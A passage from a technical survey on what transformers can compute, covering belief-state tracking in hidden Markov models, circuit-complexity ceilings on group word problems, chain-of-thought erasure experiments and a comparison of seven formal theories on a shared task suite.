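In the five-cup word problem, by contrast, early instructions affect the final order as much as recent ones. Suppose each instruction is drawn uniformly at random from the 60 rearrangements in A5. For a predictor that reads only the last 20 of 1,000 instructions, all 60 final orders are equally likely, so it is right one time in 60, the same as guessing. The same is true of a predictor that misses only the first instruction.

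A window of 20 binary symbols has about a million possible values, so a constant-depth circuit can store the best prediction for each in a lookup table. If the window grows with log *n*, the table stays polynomial in size and the error shrinks as a power of 1/*n*. The A5 word problem, however, is outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1. The same depth limit therefore predicts near-optimal behaviour on the two-state machine and failure on long lists of cup instructions.

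Both tasks are hidden Markov models, since an automaton is the special case in which the state changes without randomness. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) therefore extends the limit to hidden Markov models in general. If the two classes differ, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can approximate all of these models to within an inverse polynomial error. There are positive results for models that forget. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) proves that a belief computed from recent observations approaches the belief computed from all of them if the observations are informative enough about the hidden state.

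*Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves that, for any hidden Markov model with a limited number of states, a predictor that uses a short window is on average nearly as accurate as one that knew the hidden state when the window began. This is compatible with the cup example because the theorem concerns an average over positions. Suppose the source prints random cup instructions and, about once in 1,000 steps, the order of the cups. No predictor can anticipate the instructions, so the short-window predictor does worse than an optimal one only when the order is printed, where guessing among 60 orders adds 5.9 bits of loss. That averages about 0.006 bits per symbol, so a model can have nearly optimal loss without tracking the cups.

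### A belief built from separate corrections

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a single attention layer would approximate the Bayesian filter. It uses Mess3, a family of hidden Markov models with three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the state changes to each of the other two with probability *x* and stays the same with probability 1 − 2*x*. The new state then emits its own token with probability *q* and each of the others with probability (1 − *q*)/2.

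The filter multiplies the effects of successive tokens. A head in the first layer cannot do that, because the value vector it reads at each position reflects only the token there. It can only add these contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the filter with a sum of separate corrections:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left( b(z_s)\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi \right), \qquad b(z) = \frac{\pi T^{(z)}}{\pi T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}$$

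Here π is the belief before any token, which for Mess3 is one third for each state. The matrix *T* is the sum of the matrices *T*<sup>(z)</sup> and describes how the hidden state moves. The vector *b*(*z*) is the belief after seeing *z* alone, and multiplying it by *T* once for each later step lets that evidence age. (The paper's main text normalises each row of *T*<sup>(z)</sup> instead, which for Mess3 changes only the overall scale of the corrections.)

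For *x* = 0.15 and *q* = 0.6, a run of 0s gives these probabilities for the state that favours 0:

| 0s in a row | Bayesian filter | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Long run | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum is overconfident because it counts each token as if the others did not exist.

In Mess3, every multiplication by *T* shrinks a correction by the factor 1 − 3*x*. A token *n* positions back should therefore get attention proportional to (1 − 3*x*)<sup>n</sup>, whichever token it is. For *x* = 0.15, each further step back should multiply the weight by 0.55. The equation also implies that all value vectors for the same token are parallel, and that a position's value vector is shorter if the next position attends to it more strongly.

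To test this, Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer on about 15 million tokens for each pair of *x* and *q*, and recorded its activations for every sequence of up to ten tokens. Attention decayed at the predicted rate and hardly depended on the tokens. The value vectors formed three clusters pointing to the corners of a triangle. They were shortest at the first position, which received unusually strong attention from the second.

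They also compared the overall geometry. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the Bayesian beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal. After the attention stage, the activations formed the pattern predicted by the sum of corrections, which clearly differs from the Bayesian fractal. The feed-forward block then transformed the activations so that they closely matched the Bayesian fractal.

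The theory predicts that a network needs at least two attention heads when *x* is above one third. In this range the factor 1 − 3*x* is negative, because the hidden state changes so often that a token is evidence against its own state one step later and in favour of it two steps later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot represent this alternation. Two heads can, if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one covers the odd distances while the other covers the even ones. Single-head networks did perform worse in this range and had the wrong geometry, and in two-head networks the heads divided the odd and even distances as predicted.

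In plots by Piotrowski and colleagues, the agreement is close for *q* between 0.2 and 0.6 and worsens gradually outside this range. One possible reason is that the sum stops being a probability when tokens are very informative. For *q* = 0.9 and *x* = 0.15, two 0s in a row give a value of about 1.2. The theory also predicts the wrong sign for the token embeddings at the first two positions, and it does not describe how the feed-forward block carries out its part of the computation.

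The decay rate comes from the data source, with no parameter fitted to the attention weights. However, Piotrowski and colleagues had noticed the decay before they assumed that attention implements the equation, so the decay is weaker evidence than the relations they derived afterwards. They also obtained the equation by modifying the optimal one to suit attention, and did not prove that it minimises the loss among the functions a head can compute. Since the finished network predicts almost as well as the Bayesian filter, the constraint explains its intermediate activations much more than its behaviour.

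### Near-exact filtering in deeper networks

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, report that small transformers carry out the filter almost exactly. They generated a new random model with five hidden states and five symbols for every sequence and gave its probabilities in a header. A network could not memorise the models, so it had to apply the filter to numbers it had just read. They trained a nine-layer transformer with 2.7 million parameters on sequences of 20 observations, then compared the entropy of its predictions with the exact value. They did the same for a version without attention in the top two layers. The table gives the average error in bits:

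| Observations | Full network | No attention in top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth of the error as strong evidence for a recursive algorithm that works at any position. The network cannot be running the step-by-step filter, because its nine layers allow at most nine consecutive attention steps. The error is also about 170 times larger at 30 observations than at 20, so the network learned a computation that is much more accurate at its training length than elsewhere.

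The claim of near-exactness also needs some caution. In the same paper's comparison of architectures, the transformer's error on this task is 0.049 bits, about 650 times higher. Agarwal and colleagues say that this comparison used a smaller model, but the sizes they give are nearly identical. They also report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats from the exact predictions and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These two figures cannot both be right, because by Pinsker's inequality a divergence that small limits the average distance to about 0.007.

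The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Piotrowski and colleagues found the distorted belief halfway through a one-layer network, and that network's final activations were also close to Bayesian. The tiny errors that Agarwal and colleagues report are for the final predictions of a nine-layer network. Their task also depends little on old observations. In a random five-state model of this kind, the influence of old evidence is typically multiplied by roughly 0.4 at each step, so about 1% is left after five steps. The network has to read the header and combine a handful of recent observations, but it hardly ever needs the first observation to predict what follows the twentieth.

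Hu, Liu and Jin trained transformers with one to seven layers on several tasks, using 5 million sequences of 120 steps, and recorded the longest sequence on which each network's error stayed below a fixed threshold, such as 0.05. On random models, which forget quickly, a fixed number of layers was enough at every length. On models that never forget, such as those in which each symbol moves the state around a different cycle, the longest sequence grew at least exponentially with depth. This agrees with their proof that ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *T*⌉ layers can track a deterministic hidden state for *T* steps. The exception was matrix multiplication, on which a seven-layer network never got beyond 26 steps.

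Their hardest task used the same kind of cyclic movement but revealed the hidden state only rarely, like the occasional announcements about the cups. No transformer learned it, even for short sequences, but a single-layer recurrent network did. Transformers had learned to track such states when the training data gave the correct belief at every step, so they failed here because the training signal was too sparse, not because they lacked expressivity.

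### Beliefs inside large language models

Pretrained language models show a gap between the belief they represent and the predictions they make. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open-weight models 20,000-token prompts from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they designed for the study. The language models had to infer the process from the prompt alone, and their predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens.

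A linear readout of the activations recovered the correct belief with a peak *R*<sup>2</sup> between 0.83 and 0.99. Such scores can overstate how well a model represents beliefs, because activations from sequences with only short-range structure also scored surprisingly high in most cases. Interventions provide better evidence. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief stored at the last ten positions with one from another history, the output shifted to what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not shift the output towards that target.

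Yet on four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted only as well as an ideal predictor that sees just the last 4 to 11 tokens. Insufficient depth is unlikely to be the cause, because for most combinations of model and process, simple readouts trained on intermediate layers predicted better than the model's own output. The network had therefore computed predictive information that its output did not use. We would not expect a class-constrained optimum to lose this information before the output.

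### Description length and token cost

Other optimality explanations replace the limits of the architecture with a different scarce resource. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use description length, the size of the shortest program that carries out a strategy. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, treat the reasoning that a model writes out as a cost. They differ from constrained belief updating in how much they specify beforehand:

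| Account | Constraint | Fitted parameters | Fit | Work done by an expressivity class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piotrowski and colleagues | A head adds separate contributions with non-negative weights | None for the decay of attention; a linear map relates activations to beliefs | Close in plots for *q* from 0.2 to 0.6 | No circuit class, but the form of attention predicts the second head |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Slow use of evidence and a preference for short programs | Three | 0.92 to 0.97, by three different measures | None |
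| Hu, Roshan and Varma | An unspecified cost of reasoning | Four regression coefficients | Pseudo-*R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.16 | None |

Wurgaft and colleagues studied networks that learn from a mixture of tasks. In one setting, each training sequence lists balls drawn from one of *D* urns, and the network predicts the next colour. The memorising strategy treats the balls as coming from one of the *D* urns seen in training, while the generalising strategy treats them as coming from a new urn and estimates its proportions from the sequence. Both strategies are Bayesian but use different priors. Memorising gives a lower training loss, so an unconstrained optimal predictor would always memorise. Actual networks often generalise first and memorise later, and they generalise for longer when *D* is large.

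To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as Bayesian inference about which strategy to use. After *N* training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \ln 2 \left( K_M(D)^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta} \right)$$

Here Δ*L* is how much lower the average loss is for memorising than for generalising, and *K*<sub>M</sub> and *K*<sub>G</sub> are the description lengths of the two strategies. The network's predicted output is an average of the two strategies, weighted by these odds. Early in training, the shorter program gets more weight. Evidence for memorising then accumulates, but more slowly than the number of steps grows, because networks use their data inefficiently. Since the memorising program must store every urn, a larger *D* delays the shift to memorising.

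The length of the shortest program is uncomputable, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing the Python code and data for each strategy with four standard methods and taking the smallest file size. They fitted only α, β and γ, using some combinations of *N* and *D*, and predicted the networks' outputs for the other combinations. The predictions matched the outputs with a mean *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.97 for linear regression, an agreement of 0.92 for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The account also predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with *D*. Measurements on the networks confirmed this, although the last two drifted away from the curve.

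These results are impressive for three parameters, but the account is only loosely tied to the transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that a short Python program need not be easy for a transformer to implement. Wider networks memorised sooner, and the account captures this only by fitting a smaller β to them. An expressivity class could not replace description length here, because the same network carries out both strategies at different times. Both strategies are therefore in its class, and the best one in that class for the training data would be to memorise from the start.

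The account based on token use is much less definite. Hu, Roshan and Varma gave models a table of trials with up to 16 on–off variables and an outcome, and asked which two variables determine the outcome by a known rule such as AND. A model can test one pair of variables at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time, eliminating the pairs that each trial rules out. Two DeepSeek models and two Qwen3 models shifted towards elimination as the number of variables grew. The shift was weaker for exclusive-or rules, under which a single trial typically rules out fewer pairs, and the Qwen models hardly used elimination for these rules.

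Hu, Roshan and Varma conclude that models weigh the benefit of a strategy against its cost, although nobody trained them to save tokens. But they never write down a cost function or derive which strategy would be best for a given problem. Their regression relates the choice of strategy to the number of possible pairs and the number of trials, but explains little of the variation. They measured effort in characters and used another language model to classify the strategies, and its labels agreed with human labels in 86% of test cases. They also mention that the reasoning may be longer because attention is poor at keeping track of intermediate results.

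An AC0 circuit can solve this task by checking every pair against every trial in parallel, so the expressivity limits of a single pass do not explain why models did so badly when they had to answer without reasoning. To test whether token use is the missing resource constraint, researchers could measure how many tokens each strategy needs on the same problems and use those counts to predict where a model should switch strategies.

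## Tests on tasks whose ceiling is known

For a few tasks, circuit complexity can be used to find the best accuracy a transformer could reach, which can't be found from token costs or description lengths. He and colleagues call this accuracy the ceiling and define it as the best that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on a task with a given input distribution. They worked out the ceiling for the word problems of four groups and compared it with the accuracy transformers achieve.

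### The ceiling and the degrees of seriality

With the same limits on depth and size as for the class-constrained optimum, the ceiling at input length *n* is

$$\text{ceiling}_n = \max_{C}\; P\big(C(x,r) = y(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a random input, *y(x)* is its correct answer and *r* is a string of random bits that the circuit may use. *C* ranges over all circuits within the limits, with majority gates allowed for log-precision transformers. He and colleagues call such circuits shallow and define three degrees of seriality:

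| Degree | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently serial | Every family of shallow circuits makes an error on some input | A5, when almost every list has at most three instructions that move anything |
| Average-case serial | On long inputs, the ceiling stays below 100% by at least a fixed amount | S5 with random lists, where the ceiling is 1/60 |
| Maximally serial | On long inputs, the ceiling is the accuracy of guessing, apart from a negligible amount | A5 with random lists, where the ceiling is also 1/60 |

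When at most three instructions matter, a circuit can find them by counting and look up their product, so the ceiling is close to 100% even though some lists remain hard. On S5, a circuit can count the instructions that take an odd number of swaps, which narrows the final order to 60 of the 120 possibilities and doubles the chance of guessing it correctly.

A5 allows no such head start. The proof shows how to turn any small advantage on random lists into a solution for all lists. Given any list $g_1, \dots, g_n$ with product $y$, we choose random elements $h_0, \dots, h_n$ and replace each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1} g_i h_i$. Neighbouring $h$'s cancel, so the new list has product $h_0^{-1}\, y\, h_n$, and we can easily recover $y$ from it. The new list is also uniformly random, whatever the original was.

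If a shallow circuit were right on 2% of long random lists instead of 1/60, or 1.67%, a larger shallow circuit could use it to solve every list. The larger circuit would run the smaller one on many disguised copies of a list in parallel, count how often each answer came up, and compare these counts with a stored record of the smaller circuit's typical errors. He and colleagues trace the result to work by Miles and Viola in 2013 and give their own proof.

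### What a fixed number of passes can do

A single forward pass is a shallow circuit, and so is any fixed number of passes. Suppose a model writes three tokens. For each one, a circuit copies the input and earlier tokens into place, runs the pass, and samples a token by adding up the tokens' probabilities in a fixed order until the total exceeds a random number. Each step takes a constant number of levels, so the whole circuit is about three times as deep as the circuit for one token, however long the input is. If the number of generated tokens grows with the input, so does the depth, and the argument no longer applies.

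The necessity theorem concerns erasing, in which an experimenter replaces a finished chain of thought with something that does not depend on it, such as a row of dots or a repetition of the question. The model's answer then has the same distribution as if the model had never written the chain. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement and compute the final pass, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.

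The depth theorem limits how well a shallow circuit can imitate the chain itself. Let η be the average total variation distance between the imitations and the model's own chains. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no chain in common. Giving the model an imitation instead of its own chain lowers its accuracy by at most η, and the resulting accuracy is at most the ceiling. Therefore

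$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling} \leq \eta$$

If a model always solves A5, every shallow imitation of its chains must have an η of almost 59/60 or more on long lists. The number of rounds over which the tokens in its chains build on one another must grow with the input, but the theorem does not give the rate. He and colleagues conjecture that A5 needs a chain of at least order *n*/log *n* tokens.

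The locality theorem holds because the model computes its answer from the finished chain in one pass. A shallow circuit given the input and the chain can therefore compute the answer at least as accurately, so all the serial work is done by the end of the chain.

None of these theorems assumes an unproved separation, because each compares a model with the ceiling, whatever its value. The ceilings of 1/60 for A5 and S5 do depend on an unproved assumption. He and colleagues assume that every family of shallow circuits errs on A5 at every sufficiently large length. This is slightly stronger than TC0 ≠ NC1, which would give the same ceilings only for infinitely many lengths. That separation was still a conjecture in November, when *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) relied on it. The ceiling for parity at constant precision needs no such assumption,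 because Håstad's bound proves that it approaches 50%.

### Small transformers with and without a chain

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers and a width of 512 on random lists from A5, S5 and two solvable groups. The solvable group Z60 consists of the numbers 0 to 59 added modulo 60, like minutes on a clock. The other, A4×Z5, pairs an even rearrangement of four objects with a number modulo 5. A5 and both solvable groups have 60 elements, so guessing on them is right 1.67% of the time. A shallow circuit can multiply any list from either solvable group, so the accuracy ceiling for both is 100%.

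Some networks wrote the running product after each element. On A5, their accuracy was 100.0% at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced these chains of products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to 1.48–1.88%. Guessing would give 1.67%, and with 10,000 test lists, sampling error can account for the difference. After further training by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, networks scored 71–80% on lists of 32 elements with their chains and 1.4–1.9% without them.

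This result matches the ceiling but is a weak test of it. The same erasure also reduced networks to guessing on Z60 and A4×Z5, where the ceiling is 100%, and on parity, which a log-precision transformer can compute in one pass. These networks had learned to find the answer only by reading it from a chain, so they would probably have failed on A5 without one whatever the ceiling was.

Networks trained to answer without a chain are better evidence. He and colleagues gave them the correct running product as a target at every position, so they had intermediate answers to learn from. On A5, two-layer networks collapsed on lists of 16 elements and four-layer networks on lists of 64, while eight-layer networks were still 88.6% accurate at 64. The researchers also measured the tracked prefix, which is how far into a list a network stayed at least 90% accurate at every position. It was about 8 elements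 for two layers, 30 for four and 110 for eight. At two and four layers, it hardly changed as the lists grew. The figure for eight layers is less secure because it depends on lists of 128 elements. At 256, the training budget was too small even for Z60.

A limit on consecutive steps explains why a plateau exists, but not where it lies. The line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their A5 networks of the same width gives about 31 elements for eight layers instead of 110, although they required 95% accuracy. The eight-layer networks exceeded the 1/60 ceiling 53-fold on lists of 64, so the ceiling is not the best possible accuracy at the lengths in the experiment. It applies only once the lists are long enough for a given depth and size.

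In another experiment, four-layer networks wrote only every *k*th running product. Only the full chain worked, and a chain half as long as the list left accuracy at chance. He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but the length of an *n*/2-token chain does grow with the input. With that chain, each pass needed to add only two new elements, and four-layer networks can multiply about 30 without a chain. Xu and Sato's networks multiplied 64 group elements with 32 tokens. The failure therefore seems to be one of training.

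### Why accuracy on A4×Z5 is one quarter

Networks without a chain of thought gave the right product only a quarter of the time on long lists of elements from A4×Z5. We can derive this figure from what a network can compute by counting.

Four cups start in the order ABCD. Instruction *c* moves the first cup to third place, and instruction *v* swaps the first cup with the second and the third with the fourth. The list *c*, *v*, *c* gives BDCA, while *c*, *c*, *v* gives ACDB. Both lists contain *c* twice and *v* once, so a network that only counts instructions cannot distinguish them. The number of *c*'s, taken modulo 3, narrows the result to four orders: CABD, ACDB, BDCA and DBAC. These differ only by double swaps such as *v*. The number modulo 5 is a simple sum, which the network can get exactly, so only the choice among the four orders is left, and a guess is right with probability 1/4.

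The same calculation works for any finite group *G*. The commutator subgroup [*G*, *G*] is the subgroup generated by all products of the form $a\, b\, a^{-1} b^{-1}$. If we ignore differences within it, the order of multiplication no longer matters and counting is enough. Guessing the rest then gives an accuracy of 1/|[*G*, *G*]|:

| Group | Guessing | Commutative part plus a guess | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
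| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| A4×Z5 | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

At 128 elements, four-layer networks without a chain matched the third column on all four groups. On A4×Z5, they narrowed the answer to the correct set of four at least 99.9% of the time and chose the right element 24.9% to 25.1% of the time. On S5, all eight runs learned whether the product was even or odd at 128 elements, but only five did at 64.

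The ceiling therefore fails to predict performance on A4×Z5. A shallow circuit can finish the calculation with a second round of counting, but training produced only the first round. The number of *c*'s before each double swap, modulo 3, determines which double swap it becomes in the final order, and the circuit then counts how often each one occurs, modulo 2.

### Looking for a narrower class

If transformers belonged to a class that contained Z60 but not A4×Z5, the optimum in that class might be one quarter. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) provides several candidates by sorting state tracking into four nested levels, which it illustrates with variables in a computer program:

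| Level | What an instruction can do |
|---|---|
| r-trivial | Set a variable once |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite a variable with a new value |
| Soluble | Update a variable from its own value, as in *x* = *x* + 5 |
| General finite | Set one variable from another, or swap two |

The paper proves, in line with Chiang's account of regular languages, that log-precision transformers with average-hard attention can solve exactly the word problems in the soluble level, provided TC0 differs from NC1. Softmax transformers with less precision stay within the aperiodic level. Z60 and A4×Z5 are both soluble, but neither is aperiodic, because the powers of a non-identity element cycle instead of settling on one value. The lower levels therefore wrongly exclude Z60, which the networks mastered, while the soluble level includes A4×Z5.

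The paper's construction also has the same depth for both groups. It uses eight layers to count modulo a prime and stacks one such block for each factor of the group. Z60 and A4×Z5 both break down into counters modulo 2, 2, 3 and 5, so both take 32 layers.

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, derive even narrower classes for finite-precision transformers without position encodings. With attention that reaches back only one position, the network can retain only a limited number of recent tokens. With a modified form of soft attention, it can keep something like a checklist, whose items it can tick but never untick. Such a checklist cannot hold a running total modulo 60, because the total must return to earlier values.

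The results at 128 elements do fit one class of functions, those that depend only on how often each element occurs. For long random lists, the best such function is always right on Z60, right about a quarter of the time on A4×Z5, and right about one time in 60 on A5. But this class does not describe what the networks can compute, because four-layer networks handled lists of about 30 elements from A5, where order matters.

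Comparing the two groups suggests that training is responsible. On A4×Z5, four-layer networks were right only a quarter of the time, even when He and colleagues averaged over all positions from the 16th onwards. These networks were not tracking the first 30 elements, whereas networks of the same size did on A5. Merging neighbouring elements with a multiplication table works equally well for both groups, so the networks could probably have done better on A4×Z5 with other weights. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that training on A4×Z5 gets stuck on counting because counting reduces the loss from 5.9 bits to 2. On A5, counting does not help, so a network can reduce its loss only by tracking the order.

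Average sensitivity can't explain the difference, because changing any single element of a list changes its product in every group. The training targets clearly mattered, however, since networks trained to predict only the final answer stayed at chance even on eight-element lists from Z60.

Larger models also fail on tasks within TC0. On StateBench, the benchmark introduced with the four-level hierarchy, frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well at the r-trivial and aperiodic levels, but their accuracy dropped sharply with length at the soluble level, which is within TC0, and at the general level.

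### Open-weight models on group products

He and colleagues also described the group products in words to four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each group element became the name of an object's orientation, such as "Upright-North". The prompt listed the rotations to apply and, for each rotation, the orientation it produced from every starting orientation. The models could write at most 2,048 tokens before answering. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, in per cent, first with its chain and then with filler of the same length:

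| Task | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62 / 1 | 29 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| Z60 | 60 / 1 | 14 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| A4×Z5 | 65 / 3 | 24 / 1 | 4 / 3 |
| Parity | 64 / 56 | 72 / 44 | 91 / 48 |
| Counting marked items | 99 / 97 | 97 / 38 | 97 / 17 |

Without chains of thought, all four models did no better than guessing on A5. With them, no model exceeded 7.5% on lists of more than eight rotations. He and colleagues connect the decline on longer lists with the depth theorem, but the theorem does not imply failure at these lengths. Their four-layer networks needed one token per element, and 2,048 tokens allow 128 per element on a list of 16. Chains helped Qwen3 only from about 512 tokens on, so it evidently used many tokens for each step, and the longer calculations may have run out of tokens.

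The researchers report that erasing the chain lowered accuracy on Z60, A4×Z5 and the counting task, where they had expected almost no drop. The models worked through all three groups step by step instead of using the shortcuts. A shortcut would have been hard to find, because a model would have had to work out from the table in the prompt that the orientation names behave like numbers on a dial. Counting marked items involves no such hidden structure and is well within TC0, yet erasing the chain lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 80 percentage points at the longest length. A large drop is therefore poor evidence that a task needs serial computation.

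### Mathematics benchmarks

The researchers then turned to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and to the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American competition. They tested Qwen3-32B on all three sets, and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. After each model had finished its chain, they altered the text and forced the model to answer at once:

| Condition | What remains of the chain | Result |
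|---|---|---|
| Erasing | Nothing, or filler, random tokens or the repeated question in its place | With filler, a loss of 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, 82 on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025 |
| Truncating | The first 25%, 50% or 75% | Qwen3-32B scores 13%, 33% and 60% on AIME 2024 |
| Shuffling sentences | Every sentence, in random order | A change of at most 4.5 points |
| Shuffling tokens | Every token, in random order | About the same accuracy as with an empty chain |

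The truncation and sentence-shuffling results suggest that the models mostly copied an answer already stated in the chain. The correct answer appeared in 16%, 38% and 68% of the truncated AIME chains, slightly more often than the model gave it.

The results for shuffled tokens are harder to interpret. The correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains, and He and colleagues argue that finding it would require serial work to put the tokens back in order. But they also prove that a drop in accuracy after shuffling can come from the network rather than the chain. They built two networks that read identical A5 chains, in which the final product is repeated many times. One outputs the most common token and stays at 100% accuracy after shuffling. The other gives a fixed answer whenever the chain is not in its usual format, so its accuracy falls to chance. Qwen3-32B may likewise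 fail on scrambled text because its training included little of it.

Unlike the group tasks, the benchmarks cannot confirm the theory, because nobody knows their ceilings. On A5, a fixed network without a chain would contradict the predicted ceiling if its accuracy stayed well above 1/60 no matter how long the lists became. On MATH-500, any accuracy after erasure is compatible with the necessity theorem. The 13% to 33% that the models kept shows only that the ceiling is at least that high. Strictly speaking, the ceiling of a fixed set of 500 problems is 100%, since a shallow circuit can store the answers. A lower ceiling would require a distribution of increasingly long problems, which no one has specified for competition mathematics.

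The drops also have other plausible explanations. A model trained to reason before it answers may never have learned to solve some problems in one pass, even though its architecture would allow it. Being forced to answer after a page of filler is also unlike anything in its training. He and colleagues found similar drops, of 29 to 66 points, in 19 Qwen3 checkpoints that they had trained further with rewards for correct answers or with random rewards. A limit that holds for every transformer would explain this, but a habit from the models' earlier training would explain it equally well. Training the models to answer without a chain of thought would help separate these explanations, although training can also stop well below the ceiling, as it did on A4×Z5.

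## Seven theories scored on the same tasks

Nobody knows the ceiling for competition mathematics, but for simple tasks theorists have several conflicting predictions. For example, they have modeled transformers as both AC0 and TC0 circuits, and computing majority is impossible for AC0 but easy for TC0. In 2023 Strobl and colleagues left open whether the failures that formal models predict occur in practice, and in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta called relating the theorems to trained models a central challenge. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) derives predictions from seven theories for the same set of tasks and compares them with what networks learned.

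### What each theory counts as easy

Star-free languages are the regular languages that an automaton can recognise without counting modulo any number. For example, the strings that contain an *a* with a *b* somewhere after it form a star-free language. The strings with an even number of *a*s don't, because recognising them requires counting modulo 2.

In massively parallel computation, many machines divide the input, and each has far too little memory to hold all of it. In each round, the machines can perform any computation on their own data, then exchange a limited number of messages. Sanford and his co-authors showed that a transformer layer corresponds to roughly one round.

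Tomlinson and colleagues used bounded prefix communication, the limit on information crossing a cut in the text, for their minimum chain lengths. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this limit to explain why language models fail at reasoning over long inputs.

| Theory | A task is easy if | Proved link to transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | It needs no modular counting and is a regular language | Exact match for causal hard attention without position encodings |
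| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits without majority gates solve it | Upper bound for unique hard attention |
| TC0 | Constant-depth circuits with majority gates solve it | Upper bound for soft attention |
| C-RASP | A fixed program that counts over prefixes solves it | Lower bound for causal soft attention; also an upper bound at fixed precision without position encodings, if the program may be exponentially larger than the network |
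| Massively parallel computation | A constant number of rounds is enough | Upper bound for soft attention; a lower bound only if width grows with the input and local computation is unlimited |
| Bounded prefix communication | A constant amount of information crosses any cut | None |
| Sensitivity | Average sensitivity grows more slowly than input length | A result about learnability, not expressivity |

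An upper bound proves that transformers cannot solve tasks outside a class, but they may be unable to solve some tasks inside it too. A lower bound proves that some transformer solves each task inside the class, and transformers may also solve tasks outside it. Altabaa and colleagues deliberately ignored this difference and labelled every task inside a class "easy" and every task outside it "hard", because they wanted to know whether the abstract model resembles a trained transformer. They proved the missing result when nobody had yet classified a task. Some "hard" labels rest on conjectures such as L ≠ NL.

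### The tasks and the three tests

The suite has 19 tasks, some of them chosen because the theories disagree about them:

- **Whole-string functions:** all or any of the bits are 1, majority, and parity.
- **Indexed lookup:** report the symbol at a position named in the prompt, or combine two or three such bits by AND, OR or parity.
- **Sparse functions:** the same combinations at fixed positions that the network must discover.
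- **Binary addition.**
- **Brackets:** one or two types, with limited or unlimited nesting.
- **Induction:** one, two or three hops, each to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one.
- **Graphs:** whether an edge is in a list, and whether a path joins two points, with or without regard to direction.

The first test measured learning at a fixed size. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with a width of 256 on inputs of size 8 to 256, then tested them on new examples of the same size. They varied the number of distinct training examples from 256 to 65,536 but kept the number of training steps at 2,048.

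The length generalisation test used networks trained on problems of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. It covered 27 configurations, combining three network sizes with nine ways of encoding position. The third test gave the tasks in words, with three solved examples, to five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning was turned off because the theories describe a single forward pass.

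A task counted as solved at 90% normalised accuracy, which is

$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

where *a* is the accuracy and *b* is the accuracy of the best constant answer. On a balanced yes-or-no task this means 95% of answers correct. For addition and brackets, the whole output sequence had to be right at least 90% of the time. The grading was generous in one respect: a single successful run, or a single successful language model, was enough to make a task "easy". But it had to succeed at the largest size, which was 256 for the small networks and 128 for the language models.

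### The scores and a missing baseline

Altabaa and colleagues count how often each theory's label matches the outcome. They omit indexed lookup from the length-generalisation comparison, because they had to limit the range of positions there, and sparse functions from the language-model test, because a short prompt cannot reveal the hidden positions. Their results also determine the score of a trivial rule that labels every task "hard", which they do not report:

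| Predictor | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free languages | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Bounded prefix communication | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Massively parallel computation | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

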